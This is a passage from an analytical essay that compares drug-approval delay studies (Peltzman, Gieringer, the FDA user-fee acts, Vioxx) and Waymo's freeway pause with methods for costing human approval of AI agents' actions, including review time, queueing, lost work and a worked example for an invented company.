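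These comparisons count drugs but don't measure how much patients lost by not having them. A country could miss fifty drugs and lose little if it already had good substitutes, which was one of the FDA's replies. Wardell answered that substitutes are rarely exact. Two drugs that each help half of all patients may look equally good in trials, yet together they could help everyone if they work for different halves. That is a good reason to expect some loss, but it doesn't show how large the loss was. The dates also don't show how much of a delay was due to the regulator and how much to a manufacturer's decision to apply later in one country than in another.

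The FDA also argued that the lag protected patients. British patients did suffer more harm from new drugs over this period, as one would expect with more of them on sale. The agency's example was practolol, a heart drug with serious side effects. Wardell estimated that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally after heart attacks. Gieringer lists about 1,000 people with non-fatal injuries from the drug in Britain between 1969 and 1975. Even if Wardell's estimate was several times too high, the lives lost by keeping practolol out of the US would far outnumber the injuries avoided.

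### Drugs that never arrived

Comparing approval dates in both countries shows how late a drug was, but it misses drugs that manufacturers never developed. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many such drugs there were. According to Mulligan, Peltzman used trends in the drug market to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. He predicted 41 a year, but the actual number was 16.

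The amendments were supposed to reduce the number of new drugs by stopping those that did not work, so Peltzman also had to find out whether the missing 25 a year would have been effective. He looked for signs that the average drug had improved. If the FDA was now screening out useless drugs, doctors should have been less likely to abandon new drugs after trying them, and sales should have held up better over time, but they did not. Drugs that the American Medical Association judged ineffective also made up a slightly larger share of sales after the amendments than before. Peltzman concluded that the law had stopped good and bad drugs alike, and that its net cost to consumers was like a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

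The weak point is the assumption that the amendments caused the whole fall. Gieringer notes that the decline began some months before the amendments took effect and that a similar decline occurred abroad. Companies may have become more cautious on their own after thalidomide, because the public wanted safer drugs. Peltzman's partial answer was that the number of new American drugs also fell by 54% relative to the number of new British ones. A worldwide slowdown would not produce that gap, although it could explain part of the fall from 41 to 16.

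Peltzman also valued drugs by what people paid for them. Sales are an unreliable guide to a drug's health benefits, since worthless patent medicines once sold very well. Gieringer therefore tried to count lives.

### Lives lost to delay and lives protected

Gieringer started with the fall in US death rates between 1950 and 1977 for diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia. After consulting medical experts, he estimated that new drugs had cut deaths by 50 to 102 a year per 100,000 people. The range was 43 to 88 without tuberculosis, for which the main advance came before 1950.

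He then assumed that a delay in approval postpones all of these gains equally. The estimate of 50, for example, works out to an improvement of about 1.85 per 100,000 each year. A country one year behind misses one year's improvement every year. In a population of 200 million, that is about 3,700 lives lost a year, or 37,000 a decade. Approval times for important drugs averaged between 8 and 19 months. The lowest estimate without tuberculosis is 32,000 lives a decade for a one-year delay, or about 21,000 for 8 months. The highest estimate with tuberculosis is 76,000 for one year, or about 120,000 for 19 months.

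To estimate the lives protected, Gieringer listed the major drug accidents reported worldwide from 1950 to 1980. The United States had suffered fewer casualties than other developed countries. He attributed the difference to regulation and estimated it at 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. Most of these were disabling injuries, not deaths. On these figures, delay caused at least twice as many deaths as it prevented casualties, and possibly 24 times as many.

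The range is wide, and the true uncertainty is wider still. The share of each decline due to drugs was, in his words, a "best guess". Most of the gains came from drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short. Earlier approval also does not always lead to earlier treatment. Drugs for high blood pressure, for example, were underused for years until a public education campaign in the 1970s. On the other hand, he left out non-fatal illness and every drug that regulation had stopped completely. His count of harm was probably too low as well, because it included only reported accidents.

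His best example is timolol, a drug that prevents second heart attacks. The FDA estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, and approved it for that use seven months after the decisive study appeared. At that rate, seven months comes to roughly 4,000 to 5,800 lives. However, a similar drug, propranolol, had been on the US market since 1968. Doctors could have prescribed it to the same patients, though most were reluctant to use a drug for a purpose the FDA had not approved. The loss from the delay was therefore only the lives timolol would have saved beyond those saved by the treatments patients received while they waited.

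### What people give up while they wait

Two recent events let Mulligan revisit Peltzman's question without guessing what the missing drugs would have been. One was a set of changes from 2012 onwards that made it easier to sell generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Patients had already taken the same compounds for years, so nobody needed to ask whether they worked. Mulligan estimated that the increase in competition between 2012 and 2020 was worth about 1% of what a drug earns before its patent expires. Peltzman's estimate for the 1962 amendments was about 8% of the industry's revenue. Mulligan's figure depends on the assumptions that patents already last for the ideal time and that all the extra competition came from lower barriers.

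The other event was the approval of COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. Mulligan calculated the cost of a six-month delay in two ways. The simpler one counts the deaths that the vaccine would have prevented:

$$0.5 \text{ years} \times 500{,}000 \text{ deaths a year} \times 0.9 \times \$2.1 \text{ million} \approx \$0.47 \text{ trillion}$$

The 0.9 is the vaccine's effectiveness against death. The $2.1 million per death is about a fifth of the usual US figure, because people who died of COVID-19 would otherwise have had an average of 4.1 healthy years left, compared with 19.1 for the general population.

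The other calculation adds what people gave up to avoid infection, such as work, schooling and medical appointments. If the vaccine's arrival raises private production by 5% and halves deaths, a six-month delay costs $1.11 trillion, of which $0.85 trillion is lost activity. Mulligan's results run from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion, depending mostly on how much activity resumes when the vaccine arrives, which he assumed rather than measured. In every case he considers, the lost activity, which a count of deaths alone would leave out, costs more than the deaths.

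### A reform that made review faster

The studies above examine the effects of slower approval. In 1992 the United States tried to speed approval up with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which Congress renewed in 1997. Drug companies paid the FDA fees, starting at $100,000 for an application with clinical data, and the agency committed itself to deadlines, such as reviewing 90% of priority applications within six months. The average time to approval fell from 28.2 months in 1987–92 to 16.1 months under the renewed act.

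Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated whether the extra speed was worth the extra risk. Philipson had advised the FDA's commissioner for part of the time he worked on the study. Their formula for a drug's value to society is

$$W(a,m)=\beta^{a}\int_{0}^{m}\beta^{t}w_t\,dt, \qquad w_t=s_t+\pi_t$$

Here *a* is the time until approval and *m* is the time the drug spends on the market. In year *t* of its sale, *s* is the benefit to patients beyond what they pay, π is the manufacturer's profit, and *w* is the sum of the two. The factor β makes later benefits count for less, and equals 1/1.03 at a discount rate of 3% a year. The formula adds up the benefits over the drug's time on the market, then reduces the total according to how long approval took.

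If *w* is positive, delay lowers the drug's value. If *w* is negative because the drug does more harm than good, delay raises it. The total effect of a regulator is therefore

$$A-A_0=\Pr(w<0)\,B+\Pr(w\geq 0)\,C$$

where *A* is total welfare with the regulator and *A*₀ is welfare without it. *B* is the benefit of delaying or removing harmful drugs, and *C*, which is zero or negative, is the cost of delaying useful ones. A faster review shrinks both terms, and the question is which one shrinks more.

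The formula assumes that a delayed drug's benefits start later but last just as long. Suppose a drug brings benefits of $100 million a year for 15 years. If approval comes a year late and the drug still has 15 useful years, the loss at a 3% discount rate is about $35 million. But if a better drug will replace it on a fixed date, the late drug has only 14 useful years, and the loss is about $99 million. Philipson and colleagues shifted each drug's sales curve without shortening it, so their estimate of the gain from speed may be too low.

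Approval times had already been falling by about 1.7% a year before the acts, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated their effect. The researchers used data on 662 drugs to predict how long each approval would have taken if the earlier trend had continued. They then calculated that earlier arrival was worth a total of $18 billion to $31 billion for 284 drugs with sales data, depending on how much of a drug's value its manufacturer captures while the patent lasts.

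They converted this gain into 180,000 to 310,000 life-years by dividing it by $100,000, a common value for one year of life. The result expresses money, including company profits, in years of life, and does not measure how much longer patients lived. At $300,000 per life-year, which the researchers also considered, the same gain is worth only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) later widened the range to $14–31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

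Nine drugs submitted under the acts later left the market for safety reasons. To estimate an upper limit on the harm from faster review, the researchers assumed that the FDA would have rejected all nine under the old system and that none of them had helped anyone. Reports to the FDA linked the drugs to 3,252 deaths, or 55,601 lost life-years. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) valued the gains from faster review at $18–31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at $5.6–16.6 billion at most.

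### How one drug reversed the result

The researchers' assumptions about the nine drugs were as unfavourable to faster review as they could be, but their count of deaths was not. It came from a database of reports that doctors, patients and manufacturers send to the FDA when they suspect a drug has done harm, and a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack may never suspect a painkiller. The FDA warns against using these reports to calculate how often a drug causes harm, and reviews have found that for some kinds of drug 94% of harmful events go unreported.

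DeCanio (2024) showed how much this matters by making a new count of the deaths from one of the nine drugs. Merck introduced Vioxx, an arthritis drug, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA's reports linked it to 1,349 deaths. DeCanio instead used a 2005 study by Graham and colleagues, which compared Vioxx patients with patients on similar painkillers at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider in California. The study counted heart attacks whether or not anyone had blamed the drug. Scaled up to all US prescriptions, the difference came to between 88,000 and 140,000 extra heart attacks among Vioxx patients, about 44% of which would have been fatal.

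| | Voluntary reports | Epidemiological data |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from Vioxx | 1,349 | 38,720 to 61,600 |
| Life-years lost | 21,815 | 627,264 to 997,920 |
| Cost of those life-years | $1–5 billion | $32–232 billion |
| Highest estimate of the gain from speed ($31 billion), minus that cost | Gain of $26–30 billion | Loss of $1–201 billion |

So a reform that had seemed to gain $14–31 billion now seemed to have lost $1–201 billion. This range uses the highest estimate of the benefits, $31 billion. With the lowest, $14 billion, the loss would be $18–218 billion. The life-years lost to Vioxx alone were more than ten times the supposed upper limit for all nine drugs.

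The most serious objection to these figures, which DeCanio acknowledges, is that the FDA might have approved Vioxx even without the acts. In that case the acts would be responsible only for its earlier arrival. If they brought approval forward by one year without changing the withdrawal date, and the harm was spread evenly over the drug's five years on the market, they would account for 7,700 to 12,300 deaths, or 125,000 to 200,000 life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, before discounting, that is a loss of $12.5–20 billion, close to the estimated gain from speed. If the FDA would have approved Vioxx just as quickly without the acts, the acts caused none of the harm.

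Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, criticised the estimate of deaths, saying "These are not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model. Nobody can name the victims, just as nobody can name the patients who die waiting for a drug. A better criticism is that the estimate extends results from one health care provider to the whole country. DeCanio also took the average loss of 16.2 years of life per death from the same voluntary reports he criticised, and doctors may be more likely to report the death of a younger patient. Finally, the calculation leaves out the benefit of the pain relief Vioxx provided.

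These objections could plausibly change the sign of the total again, but the original upper limit would still be too low. Even if Graham and colleagues overestimated the deaths tenfold, the true number would be at least about three times the reported one. The episode also shows that a rare disaster can determine whether the total is a gain or a loss. A study of the same reform over a period without a Vioxx would have found a comfortable gain, but would have provided little evidence of how often to expect another Vioxx.

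### What carries over to AI agents

The cost of a delay depends on what is delayed. If an agent has to wait two hours for approval to restart a failed online shop, the company loses two hours of sales, but the same wait to tidy up some old files costs it almost nothing. Multiplying the total hours of waiting by an average wage would treat the two delays as equal. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat similarly argue that the right balance between speed and safety in drug approval depends on the disease.

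A company should also ask whether late work keeps its value. A monthly report is nearly as useful a day late, but a bid that misses its deadline is worthless. As with timolol, the loss also depends on what people do in the meantime. If an employee can do the work by hand while the agent waits, the company loses only the extra time and any difference in quality.

A company can adapt Peltzman's approach to judge a rule that stops agent projects before they start. It can compare the number of new projects before and after the rule, preferably alongside the numbers from a similar department without the rule. It can then check whether a smaller share of projects fail or lose their users than before, as should happen if the rule screens out bad ideas. If the failure rate stays the same while the number of projects falls by half, the rule is probably stopping good and bad projects alike.

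Harm needs to be measured as carefully as delay, because an estimate that counts every hidden cost of delay but only the reported damage will be biased towards too little oversight. With no approval, the invented company's agents take ten harmful actions a month, causing $200,000 of damage. If employees reported only 6% of those actions, as with the worst-reported drugs, the company would hear of about one every two months. It would estimate the damage at $12,000 a month and conclude that checking an action was worth at most 12 cents, rather than $2. It can avoid this error by examining a random sample of completed actions for damage, as Graham and colleagues did with patients' heart attacks.

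### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA's approval of a drug covers every patient who will ever take it, so it is closer to a company's decision to start using an agent than to an approval prompt, which covers one action. The company's decision can take weeks or months, and the methods above suit it fairly well. They work badly for a two-hour wait on a single action, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, a two-hour delay lowers a benefit's value by less than a thousandth of one per cent. Nearly all the cost of a short wait comes from missed deadlines and from other work that cannot start, which the company has to measure directly.

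Many of an agent's actions can also be undone, whereas Merck could not reverse the heart attacks by withdrawing Vioxx. A company can often restore a deleted file from a backup within minutes, so the damage is only the work of restoring it, and checking beforehand is worth less. Payments to fraudsters and leaks of customer data are more like the drug case because they are hard to reverse.

Drug researchers could also use Britain as a comparison. Companies that use AI agents often have no department under stricter or looser rules to compare with, because every department gets the same software under the same policy in the same week. Where policies do differ, managers have usually chosen them to suit their department's work, so the comparison has the same self-selection problem as Anthropic's figures for its automated checks.

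Finally, a regulator that waits may learn from countries that did not, as the FDA did with thalidomide. A company that postpones a new kind of agent for three months may likewise learn from other companies' accidents, but it learns nothing of this sort by leaving a routine payment in a queue for two hours.

### Waymo's freeway pause

Delaying driverless cars might itself cost lives. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from driving on freeways without a human driver. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars had repeatedly entered construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) adds that one car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it had offered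 them, which was five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

If human drivers take over the freeway trips, the number of extra injury crashes that the pause causes is

$$M \times (h - v)$$

where *M* is the number of freeway miles that move to human drivers, in millions, and *h* and *v* are the rates of injury crashes per million freeway miles for human drivers and for Waymo. If *v* is higher than *h*, the answer is negative and the pause prevents crashes.

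Waymo's overall record offers one way to fill in the formula. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's percentage. Together these figures imply about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for Waymo. If those rates applied, each million miles that moved to human drivers would cause about three more injury crashes.

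But that average covers all kinds of road, and Loupia reports that Waymo's advantage was largest in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, who are rarely on freeways. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). If the reduction on freeways were 35% and human drivers had one injury crash per million freeway miles (an illustrative figure), the pause would cause 0.35 extra crashes per million miles, about a ninth of the first estimate.

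An average over ordinary driving also doesn't show how the cars handle freeway construction zones, which were the regulator's main concern. The worst outcomes there, such as a car hitting road workers at high speed, would be rare even if the cars were dangerous. By the rule of three from the previous section, Waymo would need about 300 million freeway miles without a fatal crash to show that the rate is below one per 100 million miles. That is more than all the driverless miles in its record.

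The formula also assumes that passengers switch to human drivers on the same freeways. Some will take a slower Waymo through city streets, which could increase or reduce crashes, and others will stay at home. A full estimate would include the time these passengers lose.

California's order applied only within the state. If Waymo had kept driving on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, it would have collected some of the missing freeway data, though at some risk to people there. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that testing with trained specialists on board will continue. These tests can show how often the cars make mistakes near construction zones, but when a specialist takes over, Waymo can only estimate whether the car would have crashed.

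## Measuring review time, waiting and work that is never done

Economists who study drug approval can look up when each country approved a drug. A company that wants to measure how much time and work it loses to approval prompts has no such public record, and most of the delays last seconds or hours. It has to combine its own logs with timed reviews and answers from its staff.

### Review time

The software can log when a reviewer opens a prompt and when they answer it. The time between the two is a rough measure of review time, but it can be too high or too low. A reviewer who opens a prompt and then takes a phone call seems to have read for ten minutes, while one who checks the command in another window before opening the prompt seems to have spent two seconds. Some reviews are not recorded. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596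 pull requests that coding agents submitted to popular open-source projects, but notes that maintainers may have inspected some without leaving a comment.

The company should therefore time a random sample of reviews, using an observer, a screen recording or a timer that the reviewer starts by hand. If the timed reviews take 1.5 times as long on average as the log shows for the same prompts, the company can multiply the rest of the log by 1.5. The sample has to be fairly large, because review times vary a lot. If their standard deviation is 40 seconds, 200 timed reviews give the average to within about 6 seconds, and getting within 2 seconds takes about 1,500. People may read more carefully when they know they are being timed, so the sample will probably overstate ordinary review time a little.

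The company needs the average review time rather than the median, because it pays for all the hours. Suppose 95% of reviews take 10 seconds and the other 5% take three and a half minutes. The median is 10 seconds but the average is 20, so a budget based on the median would cover only half the cost.

Review time also depends on which actions people review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give a simple formula for the cost of running an agent with human review:

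$$C = k_m + k_h e$$

Here *k*ₘ is the agent's cost per case, *k*ₕ is the cost of one review, and *e* is the share of cases that people review. They recommend using the actual cost of each reviewed case where a company has it, because some cases take much more effort than others and each policy sends a different set of cases to review. If reviewers now spend an average of 20 seconds per action, they will probably need longer for the riskiest 5%.

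### The cost of interrupting other work

A reviewer who stops writing a report to answer a prompt also needs time to get back into the report. The full cost of the reviewer's time per prompt is

$$\text{hourly wage} \times (r + g \times b)$$

where *r* is the review time in hours, *g* is the share of prompts that interrupt other work, and *b* is the time it takes to get back into that work. Ten prompts that a reviewer answers in one sitting cause only one interruption, so *g* can be far below one.

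The log records how soon a programmer edits their own code again after answering a prompt, but they may still be working more slowly than before the interruption. An experiment would give a better estimate. In some randomly chosen weeks, the company could hold non-urgent prompts and deliver them once an hour. If reviewers finish more of their own work in those weeks while answering the same number of prompts just as carefully, the difference is the amount of work lost to the extra interruptions in the other weeks.

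For agents that hand control to a person, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring both the time until the person responds and the time until they have "competent control". Someone who responds in five seconds may still need several minutes to understand what the agent was doing.

Users also have to give an agent some of their attention while it works. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that an agent may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, so a user who turns to another task has to keep an eye on both. Measuring only the time people spend intervening leaves this out. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people working with a web-browsing agent spent an average of 23.9 seconds intervening in a standard task, compared with 93.1 seconds of agent time. But they had to watch the agent between interventions,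 and on average they gave a neutral answer when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone.

### Waiting that holds something up

The software should log when the agent stops and when it restarts. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that analyses neutron measurements of crystals, shows how to use such logs. It divides the time from the first request to the final file into user time and machine time. The whole analysis took an average of 86.5 minutes with one of the two models tested, compared with 435 minutes by hand.

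Adding up all the time an agent spends idle would greatly overstate the delay caused by oversight. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent logs at the University of Washington, found that agents spent 91.6% of the time in coding sessions waiting for the user's next message. The median wait was only 86 seconds, but about 90% of the idle time came from waits of more than an hour. Some users left sessions open for days. Capping each wait at one hour reduced the share to 64.3%. These figures cover all pauses before a user's next message and do not separate out approval prompts. The total depends mostly on how a company counts a few very long waits, most of which probably delayed no work because the user had gone home.

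A one-hour cap is also too crude for putting a price on delay, because it would cut a costly two-hour delay in restarting a failed online shop to one hour. The company should instead subtract the time that the work could have waited without harm:

$$\text{cost of a wait} = v \times \max(0,\; w - s)$$

Here *w* is the length of the wait, *s* is how long the work could have waited without making anything else late, and *v* is the cost of each hour after that. If an agent stops for two hours while preparing a report that nobody needs until tomorrow, the cost is zero. If it was preparing a quotation that a customer expects in 30 minutes, the same stop costs 1.5*v*.

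The log does not contain *s* or *v*, so the company has to ask whoever wanted the work. Each month it could pick 100 stops at random and ask when the work was needed and what the person did in the meantime. Often the delay will not have mattered. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that the most common limit on how long a deployed agent could take was in minutes, and 17% of respondents had set no limit. Only five of its 20 detailed case studies needed an immediate response, and some agents handled their requests in hourly or overnight batches.

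When an employee waits for an agent, the company should count only the working time the employee loses. The employee may do something else useful in the meantime, and *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* cites research suggesting that short breaks help people sustain their attention. If one employee waits an hour for three agents at once, the company loses at most one hour of that employee's time, not three.

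The average delay across all of an agent's actions doesn't show how long the reviewed actions wait. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) models a share *p* of cases as going through automatically in time *L*, while the rest also wait *W* for a person, so the average time is *L* + (1 − *p*)*W*. If people review 5% of actions and each review stops the agent for two minutes, the average delay is six seconds, although each action waits either two minutes or not at all. When *W* is much longer than *L*, sending a smaller share of cases to a person saves more time than making the agent faster.

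### Why queues grow suddenly

Reviewers can seem to cope well for months and then fall hours behind after a small increase in prompts. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and prompts arriving at random, the average wait before a review begins is

$$\text{wait} = \text{average review time} \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The table compares this with four reviewers who share one queue, using the formula for several reviewers that *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies to human oversight.

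| Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, four reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 review time | 0.1 review times |
| 80% | 4 review times | 0.7 review times |
| 90% | 9 review times | 2.0 review times |
| 95% | 19 review times | 4.5 review times |

Raising the share of time a reviewer is busy from 90% to 95% takes only about 6% more prompts, but it more than doubles the wait in both columns. This happens because prompts arrive unevenly and a reviewer can clear a backlog only with spare time. If a burst leaves ten prompts waiting, a reviewer who is normally busy half the time will clear them in about the time it takes to review 20 prompts. A reviewer who is normally busy 95% of the time will need about the time it takes to review 200, and another burst will probably arrive before then. Quiet periods do not make up for the bursts, because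 nobody can review a prompt before it arrives.

Long reviews make the waits longer still. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula:

$$\text{wait} = \text{average review time} \times \frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2}$$

where *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The simplest model assumes that *c* is 1. If every review took exactly the same time, *c* would be 0 and the wait would halve. In the earlier example, where 95% of reviews take 10 seconds and 5% take three and a half minutes, *c*² is 4.75 and the wait is almost three times as long as in the simplest model. A company can therefore shorten its queue without hiring anyone by sending the long reviews to a separate person.

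Real queues differ from the model in ways that partly offset each other. Several agents working on the same project may all stop at once, which makes waits longer. But an agent that has stopped at a prompt cannot send another, so the queue can never be longer than the number of agents.

Reviewers may also respond to a long queue by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational, since each minute spent on one item delays all the others. A company that looks only at waiting times might then think it has enough reviewers when they have stopped reading carefully. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, the number of approvals per hour and the time spent on each prompt. When the load gets too high, the company can add reviewers or pause its less important agents.

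A rule that sends more actions to people therefore needs a staffing plan. *SARC* adds that a review comes too late if the wait is longer than the period in which someone could undo the action cheaply. For example, if a bank can recall a payment only within 30 minutes and a flagged payment waits two hours for a reviewer, the company pays for the review but can no longer get the money back.

### How long people take to review AI-written code

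The best field data come from code review and show what happens when agents produce work faster than people can check it. They are an imperfect guide to approval prompts, because an agent can often start another task while its pull request waits.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. After the company announced the target, pull requests it labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Part of this difference may be because the labelled pull requests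 involved harder work. But the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically, which would make the measured delay too small.

That company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that automated reviewers typically started within one to five minutes.

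Other data suggest that most of the delay comes before anyone starts reading. The *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* from LinearB, which sells tools to engineering managers, covers 8.1 million pull requests. At the 75th percentile, those written by agents waited 1,055 minutes for a review to begin, compared with 201 minutes for those written without AI. The reviews themselves took 382 and 252 minutes, respectively. The agents' pull requests were larger, so the gap is not purely an effect of AI authorship.

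*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the second half. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments, so they were probably not spending the extra hours reading. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is a likelier explanation, although the pull requests may have arrived at less convenient times.

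Some evidence points the other way. In the open-source projects sampled in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' merged pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month. But the projects also reviewed a smaller share of the agents' pull requests, which may partly explain the difference, since unreviewed work doesn't have to wait for a reviewer.

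Decision times also differ greatly between agents. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), the median time to a decision was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. Codex's mean was about 19 hours because a few decisions took very long. These figures leave out the 6.9% of pull requests that were still open when the researchers collected their data, some of which may have been waiting longest. A company measuring its own waiting times should include unanswered prompts, counting the time they have waited so far.

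Because these results vary so much, a company should estimate its waiting time from a month of its own logs rather than borrow a figure.

### Finding work that was never done

Refused requests are the easiest lost work to find, because they are in the log. The company should check what happened after each one, since a refusal often changes how a task is done without ending it. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) judged the same permission differently depending on its scope, the task and the environment, and some wanted agents to stay within a particular folder. If a reviewer refuses an agent access to a whole drive and then allows it to use one folder, the agent can probably still do the task. In the same study, 22.4% of the people surveyed wanted an agent to ask every time instead of having standing permission. That figure doesn't measure lost work, because these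 people may well approve the actions when asked.

When someone abandons a task at a prompt, the session ends with that prompt unanswered. The company could list sessions left this way for a week and ask their owners whether they finished the work by hand, used another tool or gave up. Only the tasks they gave up on count as work never done. Work that moved to unmonitored tools still got done, though moving it there causes different problems.

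People may also split tasks to stay below the level at which review becomes compulsory, which leaves an unusual number of tasks just under that level. Suppose a person must approve every payment above $1,000, and the company would expect about 50 payments a month between $900 and $1,000, based on the payments on either side of that range. If there are 120, people have probably split or trimmed about 70 payments. The company loses the time people spent rearranging those payments and the protection that review would have given, but not the value of the payments themselves. He and colleagues looked for splitting at a company where engineers had a reason to inflate their number of pull requests. The median pull request instead grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

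Proposed uses of agents that are rejected before launch leave no agent logs, so the company needs a register of proposals. Someone should record each proposal's date, task, expected saving, decision and reason before anyone knows the outcome. The register will still miss ideas that people never proposed because they expected a refusal. Asking people each month "What did you consider giving to an agent last month, and why didn't you?" can find some of these. The answers will include some wishful thinking, so they are better for identifying kinds of lost work than for measuring how much was lost. Comparing the number of new projects before and after a rule, as in the method adapted from Peltzman's drug study, provides a rough check on the total.

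### What that work was worth

The person who proposed a project usually has the only estimate of its benefits, and that estimate usually assumes success. To avoid counting hopes as losses, the company should value an untried task as

$$V = q \times (B - A) - K$$

where *q* is the probability that the agent would have produced usable work, *B* is the benefit if it did, *A* is the benefit the company got from whatever it did instead, and *K* is the cost of running the agent and checking its output. If an employee did the whole task by hand, *B* − *A* is only the labour saved. The company should leave the risk of serious damage out of this formula, because it will count that separately among the errors that oversight prevents.

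The value of *q* should come from similar tasks that the company's agents have already attempted. It can be surprisingly low. LinearB found that teams merged 32.7% of AI-generated pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. Estimates based on automated tests can be too high. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests and would have rejected many that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

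But refused work may still have value. The same maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. If reviewers at a company are equally inconsistent, some of the work they refuse would have passed a second review.

For a single task at the invented company, the formula starts with the $500 the agent would save if it succeeded (five hours of labour at $100 an hour). Similar tasks succeed 40% of the time, so the expected saving is $200. Running the agent and checking its output costs $50, which leaves an expected net saving of $150. The hopeful estimate of $500 is more than three times that.

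Untried tasks may be less promising than those the company has already attempted, since people tend to start with their best ideas. If so, even $150 is too high an estimate. The estimate is too low if success would have led to further uses. The company could test this for low-risk tasks by trying a few rejected ones at random.

### The invented company's bill

The invented company has work for 100,000 agent actions a month. If a person must approve every action, 10% of that work moves to unmonitored tools, which leaves 90,000 approval prompts. If a person must approve only the riskiest 5% of actions, 2% of the work moves, and the remaining 98,000 actions produce 4,900 prompts.

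An average review takes 20 seconds under the first policy and 60 seconds under the second, because the riskiest actions need more thought. Both figures include the time reviewers lose switching from other work. Under either policy, the agent stops for two minutes per prompt, including the review. Labour costs $100 an hour. An hour of delay costs $10 on average, as it would if one hour in ten held up an employee and the rest held up nothing.

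| Monthly cost | Approve everything | Approve the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 500 hours, $50,000 | 82 hours, $8,167 |
| Waiting | 3,000 hours, $30,000 | 163 hours, $1,633 |
| Untried tasks at $150 each | 200 tasks, $30,000 | 40 tasks, $6,000 |
| Total | $110,000 | $15,800 |

Each prompt costs more under the second policy ($3.22, compared with $1.22), but there are so few prompts that the total is about a seventh as large. The value of the untried tasks is the least certain figure. If they were worth nothing, approving everything would cost $80,000 and the second policy $9,800. If they were worth $500 each, an optimistic estimate, the totals would be $180,000 and $29,800. Approving everything costs at least six times as much in either case.

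Interruptions could cost more than the reviewing itself. If reviewers needed another minute after each prompt to get back to their own work, review under the first policy would cost $200,000 instead of $50,000, as much as all the damage the agents would do with no approval.

The average cost of a prompt is also a poor guide to the cost of one more. In the simplest model, where each reviewer handles a separate queue, reviewers are busy 83% of the time if each review takes 20 seconds and each stop lasts two minutes. If the number of prompts rises by 10% with no more reviewers, they are busy 92% of the time and each stop lasts four minutes. Review then costs $55,000 and waiting costs $66,000, so the extra 9,000 prompts add $41,000, or $4.56 each, compared with an average of 89 cents a prompt before the increase. A 20% increase would keep reviewers busy all the time, and the queue would keep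 growing until the agents stopped producing new prompts or the reviewers stopped reading them.

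## Telling useful checks from self-protective ones: what studies of defensive medicine found

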